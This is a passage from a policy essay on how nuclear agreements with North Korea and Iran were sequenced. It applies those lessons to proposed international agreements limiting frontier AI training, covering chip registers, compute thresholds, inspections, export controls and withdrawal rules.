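North Korea was right that Washington had added a condition to a step already agreed. But a declaration that nobody can check is of little use, and North Korea had a strong reason to avoid checks. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scholars a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. It could hardly have built the plant without considerable earlier work elsewhere, which inspectors with the right to take samples and visit undeclared sites might have found. If the parties had not quarrelled over verification in the second phase,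 they would probably have done so in the third.

A smaller exchange failed even faster. On 29 February 2012 the two governments announced that North Korea would halt tests and allow monitoring of some nuclear work, and that the United States would supply 240,000 tonnes of food. On 16 March North Korea announced a satellite launch. Manyin and Nikitin write that American officials had reportedly warned during the talks that they would treat a launch as a violation. Each side had issued its own statement of the deal, so no joint text settled whether a satellite launcher counted as a missile.

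### What Pyongyang concluded from Libya

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American planes and ships removed the nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004, most trade sanctions in April and others in September, and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The process was closer to a fast set of matched steps, though American officials later cited Libya as a model of disarming first and being rewarded afterwards.

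In March 2011 the United States, Britain, France and others began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect a rebellion against him. Days later, North Korea's foreign ministry said the nuclear bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

This does not explain why North Korea built the bomb, which it had already tested twice. Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi either, since most of his centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) were still in boxes. But Libya could not easily reverse its disarmament, while Western governments could withdraw their goodwill once they no longer saw a reason for it. In spring 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea. Vice-President Mike Pence then warned that Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, could end up like Gaddafi if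 he made no deal. North Korea's furious reply nearly led to the cancellation of the first summit between Trump and Kim.

### Hanoi

Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018 and agreed on goals but not on the order of steps. North Korea had already blown up tunnels at its nuclear test site, with journalists but no inspectors present, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Both gestures were reversible, and by 2022 satellite pictures showed workers reopening one of the tunnels.

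At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon. His foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said American experts could watch, and that North Korea wanted relief from five of the UN's eleven sanctions resolutions in return. Those five, from 2016 and 2017, banned exports such as coal and textiles and did most of the economic damage. Trump, who said Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted, asked him to give up more than Yongbyon, including an enrichment site elsewhere. According to later press reports, Trump also gave Kim a paper that called on North Korea to hand over its weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. The summit ended early.

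Yongbyon was North Korea's only source of plutonium, so the offer was substantial. But it would have left the weapons and at least one enrichment plant intact while removing most of the pressure to give them up. The American paper had the opposite fault, because North Korea would have lost its deterrent at the start. The negotiators could have traded, for example, one plant at Yongbyon for a temporary sanctions exemption for textiles that would end if inspectors lost access. Stephen Biegun, an American envoy, had said a month earlier that the two sides could act in parallel, but they arrived in Hanoi without an agreed schedule.

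### North Korea in late 2026

North Korea now refuses to discuss disarmament. In late November 2026 Kim visited two factories that make nuclear material and called for more nuclear weapons, according to NPR's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). He described his country's possession of them as "an irreversible reality". The week before, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea was expanding its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

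Trump had hoped to meet Kim that month while in Asia. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Báo Gia Lai's *Bất đồng về vấn đề hạt nhân* (2026), says that American officials considered declaring the Korean War formally over, opening liaison offices, and issuing a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor require it to disarm. In return they wanted limits on nuclear and missile tests. Kim insisted on recognition, and the meeting did not happen. The report also gives an estimate of about 60 North Korean warheads, compared with 20 to 30 in the past.

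The 1994 framework had also promised liaison offices, but neither side opened one. The new American proposal would ask less of North Korea than the framework did, but it would be easier to verify, because seismographs and radar can detect tests without inspectors. The analyst Ankit Panda says in The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026) that North Korea wants a costly public signal, and that a recent American decision to scale back exercises with South Korea was not enough.

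### Iran's interim deal

Iran's agreements were much more precise. In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) signed an interim deal that took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and began to dilute or convert its 20 per cent stock, the part closest to weapons grade. It also stopped expanding its main plants and let inspectors into its enrichment halls daily. The powers suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money in eight instalments over six months.

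Six of the instalments were worth $550 million each and two were worth $450 million. The two smaller ones depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted half, and then all, of the agreed amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. No single payment exceeded about 13 per cent of the total, and each side could see within weeks if the other had missed a step. No other deal between governments has come as close to the model of small steps. Both sides kept to it and extended it until they finished the full agreement.

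### Implementation Day

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, dates from 14 July 2015. Its calendar tied the main relief to completed work.

| Day | Iran | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Begins its cuts | Prepares the legal orders that will lift sanctions |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | The IAEA reports that the cuts are complete | UN, European and American nuclear sanctions end or lapse the same day |
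| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Seeks to ratify broader inspection rights for the IAEA | The United States seeks to repeal sanctions that it had only waived |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Some limits continue into the 2030s | The Security Council closes the file |

Implementation Day would come whenever the IAEA found that Iran had completed a list of specific tasks. Iran could therefore bring it forward by working faster, and the other side could not delay it by calling the work inadequate. Iran finished the tasks in three months, removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipping out or diluting nearly all its enriched uranium, and taking the core out of its reactor at Arak and filling the core with concrete.

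| | Before the deals | Limit from 2016 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | About 20,000, many of them faster models |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | About 9,900 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | A year or more | About a week |

Breakout time here means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not to build the bomb, and it depends on the number of centrifuges. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and making that from natural uranium takes around 4,800 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's basic centrifuge does a little under one unit a year. At that rate, 19,000 machines would need roughly three to four months, and 5,060 would need about a year.

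Iran's stock of enriched uranium matters because enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes about 60 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60 per cent takes more than 95 per cent. A cap on centrifuges alone would have done little to lengthen the breakout time if Iran had kept ten tonnes of partly enriched uranium. Some outside analysts still thought the true breakout time under the agreement was less than a year.

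If inspectors wanted to see an undeclared site, Iran had up to 14 days to satisfy them. If it did not, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide the matter by majority vote, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China could not outvote the United States and the Europeans.

The agreement required Iran to answer the IAEA's questions about earlier weapons work by 15 October 2015, but sanctions relief did not depend on whether the answers were complete. The agency reported in December that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009, and its board closed the investigation. Unresolved questions about North Korea's past nuclear work had threatened to delay its reactors, and the negotiators with Iran avoided that problem by requiring a much less complete account.

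### Snapback

Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the Security Council's sanctions on Iran once they were lifted. The negotiators' solution, the snapback clause, kept the veto on punishment that Baruch had wanted to abolish but changed what the council would vote on. If a party to the agreement complained of serious violations and talks failed to settle the matter, it could notify the council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which a complaining permanent member could veto.

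The clause reassured governments that feared lifting sanctions without getting compliance in return. But it could only restore all the sanctions together, so it was poorly suited to a small breach, and it expired on Termination Day. Iran had no equivalent clause. If it lost the promised relief, its only remedy under the text was to stop meeting some or all of its own commitments.

### The withdrawal and the breaches

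Iran largely complied for more than two years. It slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice in 2016 and corrected it each time. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States anyway. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. A week earlier Israel had displayed an archive of Iranian weapons plans that its agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse. The archive strengthened the case that Iran had lied about its past weapons work, but most of the work it documented predated 2004, and Trump did not say he was withdrawing because Iran had missed a step.

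American sanctions returned in August and November 2018. They also punished foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European governments that stayed in the agreement could not supply the relief they had promised. The trade channel the Europeans created to get around the sanctions handled only one transaction.

Iran waited a year to respond, then broke the limits one at a time, usually about 60 days apart. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. It then began using advanced centrifuges, resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow and, in January 2020, dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges. It said it could reverse each step if sanctions relief resumed. These were matched steps in reverse, and they failed because no breach seemed large enough to justify snapback, though the Europeans protested at each one. This was Schelling's reason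 for expecting informal restraint to be simple.

Iran's breaches grew in 2021. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January, and in February it ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the agreement. In April, after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it reached 60 per cent.

### Who returns first?

When President Biden took office in January 2021, both he and the Iranian government wanted to restore the agreement. Biden said Iran must return to its limits before he lifted sanctions. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said the United States must lift all sanctions first because it had left the agreement first, and that Iran would then check that they had been lifted.

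Talks began in Vienna in April, with working groups on sanctions and nuclear limits and, later, one on the order of steps. The resulting draft traded sanctions relief for nuclear limits in phases, so the question of who went first could be solved on paper, but two related problems were harder.

One difficulty was verifying sanctions relief. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but no agency certifies that a bank in Frankfurt is willing to handle Iranian money. Many banks had stayed away after 2016 even though the law allowed them to return. Iran therefore wanted time to sell oil and receive payment before it gave up its nuclear advances.

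The other was the American promise. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. Biden could not give one, because only a treaty could bind his successors and he had no prospect of winning two-thirds of the Senate. Iran's nuclear progress had also become partly irreversible, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. By early 2022, American officials expected a restored agreement to leave Iran with a breakout time well short of a year.

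The parties came close to agreement in March 2022 and again in August. After invading Ukraine, Russia interrupted the first attempt by demanding guarantees for its own trade with Iran. During the second, Iran wanted the IAEA to drop its inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites, but the agency refused. Some of those traces came from places the stolen archive had pointed to, so the file the board had closed in 2015 helped prevent the agreement's revival.

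### Strikes and sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran through Oman. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran announced another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran on the morning of 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

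On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, seven weeks before the clause expired. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached an outline agreement with the IAEA in September, but the Europeans judged that too little. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in the council, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. The clause had worked as designed, but ten years later and after bombs had already hit Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and Iran abandoned its arrangement with the IAEA in November.

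A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. The nuclear sites came under attack again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

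The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's view that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where that uranium is now. The IAEA does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant either, although Iran declared it. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of work to repair the damaged sites. This is reassuring about those sites, which satellites can watch, but it is little help in locating a few hundred kilograms of uranium in containers.

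On 13 November Grossi's latest report proposed gradual technical measures to prepare for the inspectors' return. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He suggested that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

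Gharibabadi's suspicion may be an excuse, but a report on which halls survived would help the air forces that bombed them plan another attack, whatever the inspectors intended. The risk of cheating is just as real, because only access can show that Iran has not moved uranium to a secret plant. As in Iraq, the government has the most reason to protect the sites that inspectors most need to see.

### The two records compared

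| | Agreed Framework, 1994 | Six-Party steps, 2007–08 | Iran agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Clear for the freeze and oil, vague for inspecting the past | Dates for disabling and declaring, none for verification | A list of tasks, then relief the same day |
| Neutral judge | IAEA, at the frozen plants only | IAEA for the shutdown, nobody for the declaration | IAEA for Iran's limits, nobody for the relief |
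| North Korean or Iranian steps | Reversible in weeks, except the unfinished reactors | Reversible in about a year or less | Centrifuges reversible in months, exported uranium and the Arak core much slower |
| American steps | Oil could stop, but delivered oil was gone | The same, and the terrorism listing could return | Waivers could end with a signature |
| First break | North Korea, by secret enrichment in the late 1990s | The United States, by adding a condition in summer 2008 | The United States, by withdrawing in May 2018 |
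| Collapse | December 2002 | April 2009 | Limits eroded from July 2019 |

Clear triggers helped. Two years of arguments about sanctions on Iran ended after three months of work by Iran because everyone knew which steps would lift them, whereas the Six-Party governments spent the second half of 2008 arguing over whether verification was due. But clear triggers did not protect the Iran agreement from a US president who disliked its terms. The United States withdrew even though the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had met the conditions.

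The inspectors' access mattered as well as their neutrality. IAEA monitors reported accurately on Yongbyon for eight years while North Korea acquired enrichment technology elsewhere. Mayhew and colleagues found that participants in their workshop favoured starting with a narrow agreement and adding to it, since a narrow agreement that governments can reach is worth more than a broad one they cannot. The freeze partly supports them, because it limited North Korea's plutonium during those years. But a narrow agreement also leaves a government free to cheat outside it, so the later steps have to widen the inspectors' access before the cheating succeeds.

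Reversible steps made both agreements easier to sign and easier to leave. Iran agreed to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal because it could reinstall them if the other side defaulted, and it did so after the American withdrawal. If the deal had required Iran to destroy them, its response would have been much weaker, and for that reason it might well have refused to sign. The American waivers were also reversible, because Congress would not have repealed the sanctions in 2015. Neither government would make an irreversible concession to a rival whose next leader it could not predict.

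Iran kept accepting inspections after its deal broke down, but North Korea did not. Pyongyang expelled its monitors within weeks of losing the oil. Iran accepted full inspections for nearly three years after the American withdrawal and reduced inspections for four more, partly because it was still a member of the NPT and had to give the IAEA basic access whether or not it got sanctions relief. Because of that obligation, the outside world had a fairly accurate count of Iran's uranium until the first Israeli strikes.

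## Which order do proposed AI agreements set?

The NPT kept inspectors in Iran for years after the country's nuclear deal broke down. Governments have no comparable treaty on AI, so an agreement to limit it would have to create the inspectors as well as the limits. Researchers and AI company employees have published several proposals, and they disagree about whether inspections or limits should come first.

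Most of the proposals concern the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. The amount of computing power used, or compute, is a rough guide to what a model can do. Some researchers fear that continued training will lead to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at every mental task and that humans might be unable to control.

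### A lead of months

The United States leads in AI and China is its nearest competitor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

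The United States also has an advantage in chips. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors for them. American export controls restrict sales to China, which is building its own supply chain.

The United States was years ahead in 1946. A seven-month lead is less to give up, but a rival could also overcome it much sooner by cheating. If the United States stopped training and China secretly continued at its usual pace, the lead would disappear within a year.

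### Tools before limits

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including chief executives and chief scientists (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to the software developer Willison, the list later grew to 1,324 names, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

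The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the world to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

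This is a milder demand than inspection first was in 1946, because countries can develop a check without submitting to it. Engineers from both countries could build and test a way of measuring chip use without either side opening a data centre to the other. It is one of the few first steps that would require little of either side, but it also commits neither side to anything. The request does not set a date for using the tools or name anyone to decide when they are good enough. Baruch's speech had the same gap.

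A sceptic could add that asking for tools that do not exist lets a company support a slowdown while it continues to race. But the companies do have a real problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

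The American government can already restrict its own companies to some extent. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but they did not limit training or give the government any information about what Chinese companies were doing.

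In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators first work inside AI companies, that the industry then coordinate its pace, and that global cooperation follow. The main attraction of this order is that a company can take the first step without waiting for a foreign government. The sequencing dilemma between states arises only at the third step. By then the American companies might already have slowed down, and they would be asking China to match a restraint it had not been able to verify.

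Amodei's earlier writing suggests he would not begin with China. In June, according to The Decoder, he described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

### A ban from the first day

The proposal closest to disarmament first is a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The statement has over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not explain how anyone would check compliance. However, it is a short public appeal, and many signatories may expect any actual treaty to include inspectors.

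Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty text that such an appeal lacks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections. The main obligations would start at different times.

| Article | Obligation | Start |
|---|---|---|
| IV | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of older models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Immediately |
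| V | States register every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site | Within 120 days, with updates every 90 days |
| VI | Chip production stops at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor | Immediately |
| VII | Inspectors check how declared clusters are used, and owners switch off chips whose use nobody can verify | Once the state has declared the cluster |
| VIII | No research that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the checks | Once the technical body has classified the research |
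| X | States admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year | When the Executive Council calls for an inspection |

An operation is a single calculation, and 10²⁴ is a million billion billion. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many operations, so the ban would cover training that companies were already doing in 2024. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models, and owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

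The training ban would take effect first. It has no grace period, whereas states have 120 days to declare where their chips are. If China kept training in secret at its usual pace for those 120 days while the United States stopped, China would make up a little over half of its seven-month lag. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a cheating state would need a large cluster to make that much progress. The next table uses the draft's assumptions about how fast the chips run. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each cluster would be to find.

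| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, hard to hide |

During the 120 days, somebody with 100 hidden chips would have just enough time to complete a training run at the legal limit. A run a hundred times larger would advance the frontier far more, but it would take 10,000 chips for nearly the whole period, and intelligence services can probably locate a cluster that big. So although the ban would take effect before inspections began, satellites and other outside monitoring could cover the most dangerous violations in the meantime. Scher and colleagues also consider shorter deadlines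 for the largest clusters, but they worry that registering chips in stages would give states more time to hide the rest.

### What happens when the checks fail

Article VII requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, whereas under Baruch's 1946 plan, every doubt about inspection would have prolonged the American monopoly. The side with more chips would lose more from poor inspection, so it would have a reason to help make inspection work. However, the technical body would decide whether the checks were good enough, and the United States or China could presumably veto its decision.

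The veto would damage challenge inspections even more. Scher and colleagues based these on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to start an inspection, whereas the convention requires a vote to stop one. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but the states most able to build a secret data centre could keep inspectors out of it.

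Exposure risk is also explicit in the draft. Article XII would allow a state to attack data centres, with computer code or with weapons, as a last resort against a country that is developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason to gather chips at declared sites: "Consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary." The register would thus serve as a target list as well as an inventory. The largest data centres are visible anyway, so their owners would reveal little by registering them. Registering smaller or military ones could reveal more, and the draft allows inspectors to use more automated methods and less physical access at sensitive sites.

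### Why the draft does not wait for better checks

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government would sign such a treaty now, so they sketch a slower route in an appendix. They call it one possible pathway and do not recommend it.

In the first stage, the United States and China make joint declarations, start tracking chips and begin research on verification. In the second, they set up secure communication channels, give notice of large training runs and send each other confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the checks, and the limits take effect only in the fourth.

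The slower route therefore reverses the treaty's order. A Chinese official might object much as Gromyko did to the uranium survey, because China would report its data centres two stages before the United States had to stop training anything. That objection would be weaker than Gromyko's, because the United States would report its own data centres at the same time.

Delay also creates a problem that the nuclear talks did not face in the same form. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, as developers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years and about 4 × 10²¹ in five, which is below the level at which the draft would require any monitoring. Scher and colleagues think chips able to report reliably on their own use may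 be two to five years away.

That is a strong argument against postponing every limit until the tools are perfect, but a weaker one against the open letter, whose signatories did not demand perfect tools. Inspectors could also start work at data centres before the new chips were ready. The estimate assumes that progress continues at its past rate, so the draft restricts research as well as training.

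### Inspectors in the fifth phase

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would grow slowly out of national rules. Government safety institutes would first test new models, then share their methods, and governments would agree common standards at summits. In the fourth phase, the agency would compare companies' conduct with the standards and try out remote monitoring of chips. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the fifth phase.

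The phases run from the least to the most intrusive, as the IAEA's rules did. Its first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Late inspection also does less harm in this scheme than under a ban, because the agency would not try to prevent frontier development. A state that evaded the rules in the early years would therefore not gain on a rival that had stopped.

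States that accept the standards would be allowed to import advanced chips, a bargain similar to those offered to North Korea and Iran. But if China's own chip industry improves during the first four phases, Beijing will have less reason to admit inspectors in the fifth.

China would also have little part in the early work. The network of safety institutes that Belfield describes consists of the United States and its partners, and does not include China. China has attended the summits, but these have had a larger track that includes China and a smaller one centred on American allies. Belfield's separate plan for a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI leaves "agreements with adversaries" until its last phase. By the time China was asked to accept inspection, its rivals might already have written the standards.

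Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. That pace was reasonable for nuclear power stations, but it is poorly suited to a technology in which the leader is seven months ahead.

### Warning without a cap

Daley proposes no disarmament, so the question of when it should happen does not arise. In his example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it, but neither would have to stop training. Chip owners and AI companies would keep records that nobody could alter undetected, and a joint secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips.

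Soviet diplomats in the 1950s would have called this inspection without disarmament, but the Soviet Union accepted it for military exercises in 1986. Daley thinks governments might accept monitoring because each would get warning of what the other was doing. He assumes that both expect development to continue, that neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and that an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

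The second assumption matters most for the leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent lead would be worth 100 to the United States and warning of Chinese training runs would be worth 10, and that monitoring would provide the warning but remove any chance of the lead. The United States should then accept monitoring only if it thinks its chance of a permanent lead without monitoring is below 10 per cent. China, which is behind, has less reason to hesitate, because it would benefit from warning of American progress and has a smaller chance of a permanent lead to give up. Daley concludes that a leader who expects a decisive advantage would have no incentive to join.

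Scher and colleagues would dispute the value of 100. They think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, so the prize is worthless and there is no real incentive to cheat. If both governments were convinced of this, the order of steps would hardly matter, since neither would want to break the agreement. Inspectors are necessary because each government may doubt that the other is convinced. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough to halt.

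American willingness to accept checks that would end the country's lead therefore depends more on what its leaders believe about AI than on how good the inspectors are. The United States would give up less under a warning agreement than under a ban, because American companies could keep training models. But a warning agreement also does less to reduce the danger, since both countries could build superintelligence under full monitoring as long as they declared what they were doing.

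The agreement would also have to give early warning. Daley points out that a system gives none if it detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. He recommends that both sides start testing the checks together before their negotiating positions harden. As a precedent, he cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, though he admits that there is less time for AI.

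### Export controls and equal treatment

Scher and colleagues formally treat the United States and China as equals. Both countries have a veto, and inspectors from both have to approve medium-sized training runs anywhere in the coalition, so a Chinese inspector could stop a run in California.

In practice the two countries would give up different things. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", though American companies could keep using the stronger models they already had. The United States would also lose much of its freedom to restrict chip sales, because sales between members would normally be approved. This concession to the lagging side would come early, whereas access to chips under Belfield's proposal depends on meeting standards first.

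Selling chip-making equipment, however, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States could still prevent China from buying the machines it needs to make its own advanced chips. The draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. The agreement could therefore keep China behind in chip-making. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for access to the equipment before China declared its chips, and an American one would probably want to see the declaration first, in case China built up its factories and then left the agreement.

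The United States and China at least partly agree on what to measure. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law, like American and European rules of the time, used training compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. If governments can limit and inspect the same quantity, they can compare their concessions more easily than Soviet and American negotiators could weigh Soviet secrecy against American bombs.

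In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks belong to the first two stages of the slower route, before either government has agreed to any limit or inspection. They could still help settle the order of steps if officials agreed on what a declaration of chips should contain, which they could discuss without either side having to make one.

### How the obligations would end

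A halt to training, like a halt to weapons production, is easy to reverse as long as the state still has its chips, but governments also need to know when they may restart. Finke examined the rules for ending eight sets of agreements, including the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and found that none gave criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. The rules mainly covered what happens when one state wants to leave early.

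Finke and Scher and colleagues propose nearly opposite arrangements.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a two-year extension if the parties agree |
| Who can relax the limits | The Executive Council, by consensus | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| If governments disagree | The limits continue | The agreement ends |
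| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a state that leaves | It removes or disables them under supervision | No requirement |

The default matters because it gives an advantage to whichever government prefers it. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, either the United States or China could keep the limits forever by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's rules, a government that wanted to resume training could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to end. The side with more chips at that point would benefit most from a restart, and it could use the threat of one to bargain for weaker conditions. Finke also warns that AI companies confident of the expiry date could spend the last years preparing for it.

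He bases his four-month notice period on the time needed to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would prefer no withdrawal clause.

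Governments would also have to agree on what counts as safe enough. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, a consensus among experts, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. Finke looks at how interested parties might manipulate such conditions. Companies would try to meet the wording of a technical test whether or not they had made their models safer. If the condition was a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents with existing AI. If a joint project had to include a particular state, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

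Nobody can yet write good conditions for lifting limits on AI, so Finke would impose the limits first and give the new organisation five years to write the conditions. He took the idea of deferring a hard question from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research and left binding limits for later. He reversed its order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Governments would sign up to limits without knowing what they had to do to lift them, but the fixed end date makes that tolerable.

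Scher and colleagues offer no such date, and they ask much more of a state that leaves. During its 12 months' notice it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that has decided its security depends on leaving is unlikely to disarm before it goes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea's departure from the NPT. They mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. That would make leaving much harder, but the two governments would have to give each other the switches at the start, when they had least reason to trust each other.

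## How an AI agreement could be staged

Governments could start some checks on AI training now, but others exist only as designs or laboratory tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often do the same job in the meantime. Wary governments are especially reluctant to grant that access. Apart from satellites, the checks that are ready now tend to reveal more about the inspected country than those still in development.

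### What can be checked, and how well

| Check | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search for data centres | Works now for large sites | Location and rough size, which rivals can mostly see already |
| Chip inventories | Inspectors can count chips now, but chips that report their own location need better security | Number, type and location of chips |
| Records of chip use | Usage counters exist, but the operator controls them. Tamper-resistant traffic logs are a design | How hard the chips work and when |
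| Power sensors | Laboratory tests and simulations | Whether chips are training a model, and perhaps something about its design |
| Inspectors on site | Ready | Whatever they or their instruments can pick up |
| Re-running declared work | Possible, but needs a data centre that both sides trust | The model, data and code, to that data centre |
| Cryptographic proofs | Research | Little in principle, but current versions can expose parts of the model |

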